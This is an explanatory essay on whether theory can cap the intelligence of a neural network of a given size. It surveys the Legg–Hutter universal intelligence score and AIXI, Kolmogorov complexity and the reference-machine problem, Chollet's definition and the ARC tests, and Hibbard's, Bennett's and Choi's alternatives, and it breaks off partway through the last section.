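# Can theory bound the intelligence of a neural network of a given size, and what stands in for a formal definition of intelligence?

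## What would a bound on intelligence for a given size require?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers that a training process sets. The size of a network is the count of these numbers, which ranges from thousands to trillions. Neural networks run today's chatbots, coding agents and image generators, and for years developers improved these systems mainly by making the networks larger and training them on more data. This raises the question of how intelligent a network of a given size could be. Mathematics might seem able to answer it with an upper bound, a level of intelligence that no network of that size can exceed however well it is trained.

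Forecasters have a practical interest in a bound on intelligence for a given network size, because it would limit how far better software alone could improve AI on existing computers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of progress beyond human-level AI, compares more efficient algorithms to a larger stock of hardware, because they let the same chips do more work. If AI systems took over the research that produces those gains, each gain might speed up the next without any new chips, and it would matter a great deal where this progress stopped. The simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, holds computing power fixed and therefore needs a ceiling on software improvement. Some ceiling must exist, since no software could make a pocket calculator perform like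 a top human expert. But Forethought says its estimate of the remaining room for improvement, 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the first AI that can fully automate AI research, rests on "a fair amount of guesswork", part of which a theorem about networks of a given size could replace.

### Networks, forward passes and chains of thought

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by the strength of its connection, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function and passes the result on. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the output it should have given and adjusts the connection strengths, or weights, slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this on billions or trillions of examples. The weights and a smaller number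 of similar values learned in training are the network's parameters, and they determine how it behaves. Nobody specifies what the layers should look for. In an image network, the first layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes while deeper layers combine these into faces and objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts.

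A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one forward pass, the network runs the text through its layers once and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text until the answer is complete. The number of layers limits how many steps of calculation can follow one another in a single pass.

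A model can get round that limit by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers and reading that text back in later passes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something "dark as night in the morning light" that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and added a confident line-by-line justification. A system with one went through the clues, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. The better answer took more computation. Longer chains of thought do not always help, and some are irrelevant or repetitive, but using more computation when a model is run has become one of the main sources of improvement since early 2025.

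### What counts as size

Developers usually describe a network's size by its number of parameters. Its bit-size is that number times the bits used to store each parameter, which may be 32, 16, 8 or even 4, depending on how finely engineers round the values. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each has a bit-size of 1.12 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes. Rounding the same parameters to 4 bits shrinks the file to 35 gigabytes. Bit-size is the safer measure for a theorist because a single parameter of unlimited precision could hold an unlimited amount of information in its decimal places, so a bound based on parameter count alone would need a further assumption about precision.

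Size can also mean the amount of computation used to produce an answer. In a network that uses all its parameters for every token, each parameter enters into roughly one multiplication and one addition per forward pass, so the 70-billion-parameter model performs about 140 billion operations per token. A ten-token answer takes 1.4 trillion. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of working first, the total rises about a thousandfold, while the model's file remains 140 gigabytes. A "mixture-of-experts" model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so it can have a great many parameters while doing only modest computation per token. Anyone who proposes a bound "for a given size" has to specify which quantity they mean and whether the chain of thought can be any length.

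### Two games with a ceiling

An upper bound on a quantity is a value it cannot exceed, and a lower bound is a value it at least reaches. Lower bounds on ability are easy to establish. For example, if a model proves a theorem, we know it can prove at least that theorem. An upper bound requires an argument about everything the model could do, including tasks nobody has thought to give it. An upper bound can also be true but too loose to be useful, like the statement that no human is taller than a kilometre.

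Games can show what an upper bound on intelligence would look like. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a world that contains only tic-tac-toe, where the goal is to win or at least not lose. Nobody there would dispute what intelligence means. Optimal strategies exist, and programs easily learn them by playing against themselves. Once a program plays optimally, it cannot improve further, and faster hardware would only produce the same moves sooner.

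The game is small enough that we can calculate a size sufficient for perfect play. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a cross or a nought, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. A table that stores the best reply to each in four bits takes up fewer than 80,000 bits, or about 10 kilobytes. With this table and a few lines of code to look up replies, a player plays perfectly, so no larger player can do better.

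To fill in such a table, a program works backwards from finished games. It marks every final position as a win, a draw or a loss. For each earlier position, it assumes that the player to move will choose their best continuation, and it carries the result back move by move to the empty board. The same procedure, minimax search, would in principle work for chess, so chess also has a best way to play. But the search is far too large to carry out, so chess programs can keep getting closer to perfect play but will not reach it. Hutter judges the search infeasible in our universe, though he adds in an aside that there might be enough matter to build a perfect chess player, and probably not enough for a perfect Go player.

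Chess also shows that whether intelligence is bounded can depend on the scale used to measure it. If perfect play has an intelligence of I = 1, the scores of steadily improving programs approach 1 and can go no higher. If the same programs are scored by 1/(1 − I), a program at 0.99 gets 100, one at 0.999 gets 1,000, and the score grows without limit as play approaches perfection, although the programs' moves are the same. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.501 is only a tiny bit better than one at 0.5. That seems right for chess, but it is a judgement about what the numbers mean, and a ranking of the programs would not settle it because both scales put them in the same order.

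### The three ingredients, and the missing one

A bound of the kind the forecasters want needs a notion of size, a measure M that gives every system a score, and a theorem that M(network) ≤ B(s) for every network of size at most s, where B(s) can be worked out in practice. Tic-tac-toe has all three on a small scale. Chess has a measure, results against best play, and any of the notions of size will do. But the same ceiling applies to chess players of every size, so we would need a further theorem to cap what a one-megabyte chess program can achieve.

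A network of a given size has a maximum score once the measure of intelligence, the architecture and the rules for running the network are fixed. For example, a network of 1.12 trillion bits has at most 2 to the power of 1.12 trillion possible settings, and a finite list of scores has a highest entry. But this argument doesn't indicate how high the maximum is. Nobody can find out by trying all the settings, because, as in chess but on a much larger scale, there are too many possibilities.

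The notions of size used for chess also apply to general intelligence, but the measure of performance does not. Hutter remarks that hardly anyone would call Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, intelligent in the general sense, because it could do nothing except play chess. General intelligence has no equivalent of a won position, so a definition must specify which tasks count and how much weight each gets. Hutter points to a collection of more than seventy definitions from philosophy, psychology and AI research, but no theorem can be stated until someone picks one and makes it exact. One exact candidate is the Legg–Hutter score, which adds up the reward a system can expect in every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. Theorists rely on two ideas from the theory of computation to define "simpler" and to treat networks of limited size as mathematical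 objects.

### Universal machines and shortest programs

A Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is a computer that consists only of an endless tape, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each cell holds a 0, a 1 or a blank. At each step, the machine follows the rule for its current state and the symbol under the head. The rule determines whether the machine writes a symbol or moves one cell left or right, and which state comes next. When no rule applies, the machine halts. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) shows how to write any such list of rules as a string of 0s and 1s. One machine can therefore read another machine's rules from its own tape and imitate it step by step. A machine that can do this for every other machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.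 Ignoring memory limits, Python, C and the game Minecraft can all compute exactly the same functions.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes a chosen universal machine U produce x:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

The string "01" repeated a million times is two million digits long, but a one-line program can print it. Two million digits from fair coin tosses almost certainly have no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program for them is in effect "print" followed by all the digits. Bédard points out that we cannot distinguish the two strings by probability alone, because a fair coin is equally likely to produce either.

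Most strings, like the coin tosses, can't be compressed much. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program produces at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

The value of K(x) depends on the machine. A language with a built-in command for alternating digits would make the first string cheaper still. But the dependence has a limit. Suppose x has a short program in Python and someone wants a program for it in LISP, an older language. They can write a Python interpreter in LISP and put it in front of the Python program. The result is longer by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. For any two universal machines U and V of the standard kind, it follows that

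|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x,

where the constant c depends on U and V but not on x. Bédard treats the constant as irrelevant for strings that are long enough. For short ones it can swamp everything: if c is 100,000 bits, two machines may well disagree about which of two 64-digit strings is the simpler. Genewein and colleagues concede that in practice the choice of machine may be more than a theoretical nuisance.

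Another obstacle is that no program can compute K(x) for every x. To confirm that a program for x is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter candidate, but some candidates run forever, and no general method can distinguish them from those that are only slow. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) explains that we can still approximate K from above. The length of any program we find for x is an upper bound on K(x), and finding a shorter program lowers that bound, but in general we can't know whether we have found the shortest.

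A trained network's parameters, written out in order, form a string, so the network has a Kolmogorov complexity too. Its size in bits caps that complexity, because a program can always just print the parameters. Any theorem about all strings of limited complexity therefore also applies to networks of limited bit-size. For the 140-gigabyte network, K is at most 1.12 trillion bits plus a small overhead, but it may be far lower. For example, a network of the same size with every parameter set to zero computes nothing of interest and can be described in one line.

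## Is there a formal definition of general intelligence, and does it have a maximum?

There is a formal definition of general intelligence, and it has a maximum. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and identified a common core: intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically. The resulting Legg–Hutter score gives every possible agent a number between 0 and 1.

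### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The reward conveys the goal, because a tester can't assume that an agent understands instructions. An environment can reward winning at chess, finishing a maze or predicting the next word of a text, so the framework covers almost any task.

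Legg and Hutter illustrate the interaction between an agent and an environment with a game in which a player guesses the number of heads in two coin tosses and earns a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads come up a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is to guess "one" in every round. If the coins are biased, a good player keeps count of the results and changes its guess. Formally, an agent π is a rule that takes the whole history so far and returns a probability for each action. An environment μ is a rule that takes the history and returns a probability for each observation and reward.

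An agent's result in one environment is the sum of its rewards, but someone has to decide how much weight to give late rewards relative to early ones. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), which presents an earlier version of the definition, describes an environment that gives a reward of 1 when the agent plays 1 and no reward when it plays 0. One agent plays at random, while another plays 0 for the first 100 rounds and 1 after that. The random agent leads by about 50 to 0 after 100 rounds but trails by about 2,500 to 4,900 after 5,000.

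A common remedy is to multiply rewards by a discount factor, such as 0.95, for every step of delay. But an agent with that factor has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, which is enough for tic-tac-toe and too few for chess. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that each environment's own schedule of payments determines how much patience it calls for. The value of agent π in environment μ is then its expected total reward:

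V(μ,π) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

### Weighting every environment

Legg and Hutter take "a wide range of environments" to mean all the environments that a computer program can describe. These can involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, because there are infinitely many and they cannot all have the same weight.

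Their justification is Occam's razor, the principle that among explanations that fit the evidence we should prefer the simplest. Intelligence tests already rely on it. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but a tester would mark 58 as wrong. Legg and Hutter measure the simplicity of an environment by its Kolmogorov complexity K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and give it the weight 2^−K(μ). Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The score of agent π is the weighted sum of its values in all these environments:

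Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(μ,π)

Deep Blue gets a very low score by this formula because it excels only at chess, an environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only records which action has led to reward after which observation, because that learner can exploit some regularity in a great many simple environments.

Suppose there were only three environments, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simplest and 0.2 in each of the others. Agent B earns 0.3 in the simplest and 0.9 in each of the others. Their scores are

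A: 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.525

B: 1/2 × 0.3 + 1/4 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.4875

A comes out as more intelligent, although B does far better in two of the three environments.

### The agent with the highest score

Υ is also the reward to expect if the agent is put into an environment drawn at random, with the weights as probabilities. The highest-scoring agent is therefore the one that makes the best possible choices knowing these probabilities but not which environment was drawn. Hutter had already defined this agent, called AIXI, and he and Legg derived the score from his theory of it, so AIXI has the highest score by construction.

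AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and uses the weights as its initial probabilities. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lower the others. Before each action, it considers all possible futures, weighted by the current probabilities, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. For example, suppose only two hypotheses are left, one in which pressing the left button always gives a reward and a less probable one in which pressing the right button does. If the rewards are equal, AIXI presses left. If no reward comes, it rules out the first hypothesis and presses right from then on.

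AIXI does not do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who answers "Yes" gets the note, so after a few rounds every sensible player answers "Yes" each time. But the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" in round 13. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly argues that in the real world, agents that start with a good deal of knowledge about the Earth can beat AIXI. For example, a car driven by AIXI would be unsafe for its passengers.

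The highest score is slightly below 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that the computable environments include a "hell" that always gives zero reward and a "heaven" that always gives the maximum. Every agent's score includes both, so it lies strictly between 0 and 1.

### Approximating a score that nobody can compute

No program can compute the score or AIXI exactly, because both use weights that depend on K, which is incomputable. Even if the weights were known, going through all possible futures would take far too long. Genewein and colleagues note that computable algorithms can approach AIXI from below and improve with more computing power, but the resources that brute-force versions need grow very rapidly with each equal step in intelligence.

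We can estimate an agent's score by sampling. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. A program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^−ℓ, so short programs appear more often, and the estimate is the agent's average reward over the sample, with no further weighting. To avoid programs that run forever, they discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, which left about 90% of them. They also ran each program a second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

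They tested several learning programs, most of them on 10,000 samples. After 100,000 cycles in each environment, the programs ranked as they had expected. An agent that only tracked the average reward of each action came near the bottom, standard learning algorithms came above it, and a computable approximation of AIXI came first. On shorter runs the AIXI approximation lost its lead because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn. Its score rose consistently when it spent more effort on planning. These results suggest that the definition behaves sensibly for simple agents, but a sample of this kind only estimates how well one agent does, not how well a better agent of the same size could do.

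### The choice of reference machine

Since K depends on the choice of universal machine, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, so does every weight in the score. On another machine, the environment that was the most complex of the three in the example could have the shortest program. With the weights reversed to 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, the scores become

A: 1/8 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.2625

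B: 1/8 × 0.3 + 1/4 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.7125

Now B is far ahead, although neither agent has changed.

A change of machine can alter K by at most a constant c, but this limit does little to keep rankings stable, because c extra bits divide an environment's weight by 2^c. In the example, a shift of two bits reversed the ranking. The score also depends mostly on environments with short descriptions, for which the constant matters most. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments of complexity 100 bits or less determine an agent's score almost completely, even though almost all environments are more complex.

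Leike and Hutter showed how bad the dependence on the reference machine can get. They take any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and construct an environment that works normally as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever deviates, it enters "hell", where the reward is zero forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. An AIXI built for that machine might start with a 99% probability that deviating leads to hell. While it follows the policy, this environment looks exactly like a normal one, so no observation ever lowers that probability. Deviating has an expected reward of at most about 0.01, and AIXI will keep to the policy as long as the policy's expected reward is higher than that. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic.

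An AIXI built for one machine can score as close to the minimum as we like when another machine supplies the weights. Any computable policy, even "do nothing", can score as close to the maximum as we like with the right choice of machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of machine.

Predictors don't have the same problem. A program that predicts a sequence by weighing all possible explanations makes only a fixed number of extra mistakes on a different machine, and it receives the right answer after every guess. An agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, so if its initial weights make it avoid an action, it may never observe the results that would show those weights were wrong.

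### Can anyone choose the right machine?

Legg and Hutter were aware of the problem in 2007. They proposed allowing only simple reference machines and expected the differences between those to be minor for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness found some support for this, as their rankings stayed much the same when they changed the number of symbols on the tape or the order in which the environment reported rewards and observations. But these were small modifications of a single machine, and they acknowledge that they had provided only one data point.

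It is hard to state a rule that would exclude the bad machines. One idea is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short translation programs. But Leike and Hutter calculate that their dogmatic machine needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the standard one, even when disobedience has an expected reward of no more than 0.001. The translation program in the other direction is also short if the dogma is simple. Such a rule would still require someone to choose the standard machine first. Another idea is to use how easily universal machines simulate one another to find a stable distribution over them that favours the natural ones, but no such distribution exists.

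Averaging over all machines still requires a choice, because the average needs weights, and choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies predictors that average this way and proves that they form the same class as predictors built on a single machine.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) partly fixes this problem by allowing negative rewards and requiring a machine that treats rewards and punishments symmetrically. If an agent scores x on such a machine, its mirror image, which seeks punishment wherever the original seeks reward, scores −x. An agent that does nothing is its own mirror image, so it must score zero, which rules out the most absurd of Leike and Hutter's examples. But many machines are symmetric, and they can still rank other agents differently. The same paper suggests that this dependence on the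 choice of machine could be an advantage, because there may be many kinds of intelligence. For example, a machine on which chess-like environments have the shortest programs would give a measure of chess intelligence. This is a reasonable way to use the formula, but it gives up on a single ceiling for general intelligence, since each machine has its own maximum.

### Objections to the weights and to the scale

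Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but reject the preference for simple ones altogether. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They find "simplicity" vague and note that the universe contains both simple and complex things, from elementary particles to galaxies and from single cells to mammals. Machine learning has good reasons to favour simple models, which often take less compute and generalise better to new data, but those reasons don't require the world itself to be simple.

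Some preference for simple environments is unavoidable. Only finitely many environments have descriptions shorter than any given length, so for the weights to have a finite sum, the very complex environments must together receive little weight. But this does not justify halving the weight with every bit, and it does not determine how to rank the environments that carry most of the weight. Dominitz and Manski's objection therefore still applies to the part of the formula that determines most scores.

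Without weighting environments, we could call one agent better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Decision theorists, including Dominitz and Manski, use this test to eliminate bad options. Leike and Hutter proved that, across all computable environments, it eliminates no agent, not even one that acts at random. If two agents behave differently, some computable environment rewards the first agent's action where they differ and punishes the second's, and another does the reverse. Without weights, therefore, there is no ranking of agents across all computable environments and no meaningful maximum.

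Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, doubt that generality can have a degree. They argue that the set of tasks is usually undefined or infinite, so definitions of general intelligence tend to be "vague, incomputable, or unquantifiable in degree". They compare models instead. For a given set of tasks and a pass mark, one model is more general than another if it passes more of the tasks and does at least as well on the remaining tasks that the other passes. If the pass mark is 0.5, B from the earlier example passes two tasks and A passes one, but B scores lower than A on the task that A passes, so neither is more general. Such a comparison can show that one model has overtaken another on a list of tasks, but it gives no number for a theorem to bound.

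### AIXI as a ceiling for today's AI

In a 2026 Google DeepMind study of progress beyond human-level AI, Genewein and thirteen co-authors, including Legg and Hutter, say they do not use the score literally. They use it to picture a continuum from a system about as intelligent as a typical human, through one that outperforms large organisations of experts at nearly everything, to AIXI, which they call the strongest known theoretical upper bound for machine intelligence.

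They also warn against comparing AIXI with a trained model. AIXI is a learning algorithm that begins with no data, so it should be compared with a network architecture and its training method, judged by total reward over its lifetime. A trained chatbot has already been trained on much of the internet, so the fair comparison is with an AIXI given the same data. Even then, a specialised system may do better than AIXI on a particular set of tests. AIXI is certain to do better only as the tests broaden towards all computable tasks.

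Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the tasks to those of present or future human interest, which would make the score more relevant to practical AI. But a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. They also suggest that developers might reduce the reference-machine problem in practice by training on as much varied data as they can collect. The maximum is thus best established for a task set much broader than anything people want from AI, and less certain as the tasks come closer to ordinary use.

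### How much room is left above humans?

The existence of a maximum does not show how far humans are below it. The rescaling that Hutter used for chess also works for this score. If the highest score is Υmax, then 1/(Υmax − Υ) ranks agents in the same order but grows without limit as an agent's score approaches AIXI's. A bounded score is therefore not enough to determine whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

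Hutter adds that very small differences in score near the top might matter enormously. In a society of agents close to AIXI, they could decide which agents survive, much as a split second can decide a race. The weights make this more plausible, because much of what people would call genius could change the score by too little to measure. An environment whose shortest description takes 1,000 bits has a weight of 2^−1000, or about 10^−301, so an agent that went from complete failure to complete success in it would raise its score by no more than that if nothing else improved.

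No one knows how close humans are to the maximum. Hutter doubts that they are close and sees no good argument that they should be, given how far they surpass dogs and how far dogs surpass worms, but he can't rule it out. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

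### A formula without size

A bound for networks of a given size needs a formula that includes size, and the Legg–Hutter formula doesn't. It scores only an agent's behaviour, written π, so two networks that always act alike get the same score even if one has a thousand times as many parameters. Legg and Hutter left resources out on purpose. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. They would also give full credit to an impossibly large table of prepared answers, as long as it worked. They consider intelligence per unit of computation an important goal for AI research, but a separate quantity from intelligence itself.

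In 2007 Legg and Hutter knew of no proof that computable agents' scores are capped at some level below AIXI's. Leike and Hutter later showed that no such cap exists for a version of the score that discounts later rewards. A finite table can list what AIXI would do in every situation that could arise in its first k steps. If k is large enough, the rewards after that hardly matter, and an agent that follows the table scores as close to the maximum as we like. A computer could in principle store the table and look up each action, although no general procedure exists for filling it in.

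The table would be enormous. If the environment can send only four signals in each cycle, an agent may face more than a trillion histories after 20 steps and about 10^60 after 100, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Any ceiling below AIXI's must therefore come from a limit on the agent's size or computing time. Some such limit must apply to a 140-gigabyte network, but Leike and Hutter's theorem doesn't show what that limit is, because it only describes a size that would be sufficient. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* argues that anyone is unlikely to prove much about the score's structure, because a theorem would either depend on the particular choices in the definition or be too general to be strong.

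## Do the rival formal definitions yield a bound tied to size?

No rival definition yields a useful upper bound on the intelligence of a network of a given size. Most leave size out, as the Legg–Hutter score does. One includes network size in its formula, but it gives larger networks lower scores and sets no limit on a program that can run in a loop. The definitions also differ on what intelligence is, and some researchers conclude that looking for a single definition is a mistake.

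### Intelligence as efficient learning

Developers can buy skill. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, they can make a system as good as they like at one task without making it any better at new ones. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. His formula averages over a chosen set of tasks, called the scope. Each task contributes

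value of the task × skill reached × expected [ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

The last three quantities are all fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program already in the system's starting state. Experience is the relevant, new information the system receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing even given both the starting system and the shortest program that is perfect on the training examples.

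Suppose the shortest adequate program is 1,000 bits long. The starting system supplies 200 of those bits and training supplies 300, so priors are 0.2 and experience is 0.3. If the shortest program that fits the training examples lacks 600 of the bits, the generalisation difficulty is 0.6 and the ratio is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2. A slower learner that needs some of the information repeated might have an experience of 0.6 from the same training, which lowers its ratio to 0.6/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75.

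Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest program that fits both points labels anything above zero "true". The next point, −0.1, is also "true", so the short program gets it wrong. A program that stored the earlier points and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right, but it is longer. Handling unfamiliar cases can therefore require a longer program, although Chollet derives no bound from this.

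The size of a network hardly affects its score. Only information relevant to the task counts as priors, so a vast store of irrelevant knowledge lowers the score by almost nothing. Chollet also separates the system that learns from the program it produces. He treats the method that builds and trains a game-playing network as the intelligent system, and the finished network as a "skill program" that has skill but no intelligence of its own. A language model that works out a new puzzle from a few examples in its prompt is arguably a learner too, but whatever it learned earlier about such puzzles then counts among its priors and lowers its score. On this definition, it makes little sense to ask how intelligent a network could be "however well it is trained", because the training is either what is being measured or a source of priors that lower the score.

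Nobody can compute Chollet's formula exactly, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. It also has no stated maximum. Generalisation difficulty cannot exceed 1, but priors and experience can be close to zero. The result depends on the scope and on the value someone assigns to each task. Chollet accepts this dependence, rejects a single absolute scale and recommends human tasks as the scope. He says he is not offering the "one true" definition, and suggests that others could add a penalty for computation, which would bring in one kind of size.

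### What the ARC tests measure

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in the spirit of his definition. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule and draw the missing grid for a new case. The score is the share of puzzles solved and isn't calculated from his formula. Chollet lists the lack of a measure of how much generalisation each puzzle requires as a weakness.

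The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, says in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that the first two versions measured "passive fluid intelligence", while the third puts agents into unfamiliar interactive environments. The agents have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Scores rose quickly. ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports that in the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, against a human baseline of 100%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

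That result came from a standard setup in which the model carries forward only the notes it saves. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reported that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI software that preserves its hidden reasoning between steps. The network was the same in both cases, so its size alone cannot determine the score.

Very small networks also do better on the older puzzles than their size might suggest. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters, one ten-thousandth as many as a 70-billion-parameter model. It solves about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's main competition solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2. Every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public. The small network is a specialist,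 so its score is weak evidence about general intelligence, but it shows that guessing a ceiling from a parameter count would be risky.

### Intelligence as the hardest opponents beaten

The Legg–Hutter score gives the most weight to the simplest environments. Bill Hibbard proposed the reverse in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011). He arranged environments in numbered classes of increasing difficulty and defined an agent's intelligence as the number of the hardest class it can master.

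The basic version is a guessing game. In each round, a predictor and an evader each choose 0 or 1. The predictor wins if the choices match, and it has mastered an evader if it wins every round from some point on. An evader that alternates between 0 and 1 is easy to master. One that simulates the predictor and plays the opposite always wins, but it needs enough computing time to run the simulation. Hibbard therefore sorts evaders into numbered classes by how fast their computing time grows as the game goes on, using a list of ever faster-growing functions. A predictor of intelligence 5 masters every evader in class 5 but not every evader in class 6.

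This scale has no top, because every class of evaders has a predictor that can master it. The predictor goes through a list of the evaders in the class, discards those that would have played differently from the real opponent so far, and assumes the opponent will play as the first remaining one would. After finitely many mistakes, it settles on an evader whose moves match the opponent's from then on.

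This takes an enormous amount of computing time, but the program is short. The predictor for class one million needs only about 20 more bits than the predictor for class one, to store the larger number. Limiting computing time therefore caps Hibbard's measure, but limiting program size barely does. No test can establish the score in general, because each class contains infinitely many evaders and no finite game can show that a predictor will never lose again. Hibbard also gave a version for finite machines that accounts for how many steps an agent needs to pass.

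Alexander and Hibbard revised the idea in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021). They still based intelligence on how fast the running times of the beaten opponents grow, but they described Hibbard's original way of turning growth into a number as somewhat arbitrary. An agent's score depends on where each function happens to stand in the list, much as the Legg–Hutter score depends on the reference machine. One of their several replacements uses big-O notation, which classifies growth rates, to give an agent a label such as "beats every opponent whose computing time grows no faster than n²". This is less arbitrary, but it doesn't produce a single number and needn't rank every pair of agents.

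### An upper bound from weak rules

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, claims an upper bound on intelligent behaviour. What a program does depends on the reference machine that interprets it, so he thinks no claim about the intelligence of software alone can be objective. He instead treats a system as part of its environment and describes both with statements that are true or false of the environment's states. The statements available to a system are its vocabulary.

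A policy is a set of these statements that the system's outputs must satisfy. Its weakness is the number of fuller descriptions compatible with it. If a vocabulary has four statements that can all be true together, a policy containing one of them is compatible with 2³ = 8 such descriptions, counting the policy itself, and a policy containing two is compatible with 4. If both policies give exactly the right outputs for the examples so far, Bennett prefers the first. It requires less, so it is more likely to stay correct when the examples turn out to belong to a larger task.

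For any task, the upper bound is then the weakest correct policy in the vocabulary that allows the weakest policies. The best vocabulary contains every possible statement, one for each subset of the environment's states. An environment with 300 states has about 10^90 subsets, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Bennett calls the bound unattainable in practice because we can only build systems with finite vocabularies, and because a very large vocabulary could make tasks intractable. He expects general AI to be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed, but his theorem doesn't quantify the limit.

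The argument that weak policies generalise best assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett defends this assumption on the ground that nothing in the environment favours one goal over another. But the tasks people care about are not an even sample of all the tasks that can be described, and which tasks can be described depends on the vocabulary. The argument therefore still depends on a choice of how to weight tasks.

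With a small vocabulary, anyone can compute weakness by counting, although each added statement can double the number of combinations. The vocabulary is also a kind of size, but Bennett gives no rule for converting parameters or bits into statements, so we can't calculate his bound for a 140-gigabyte network.

### A formula that contains size

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines the "intelligence density" of a system S as

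I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

C is the system's description length, which for a neural network is the total size of its weights. N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help describe the other.

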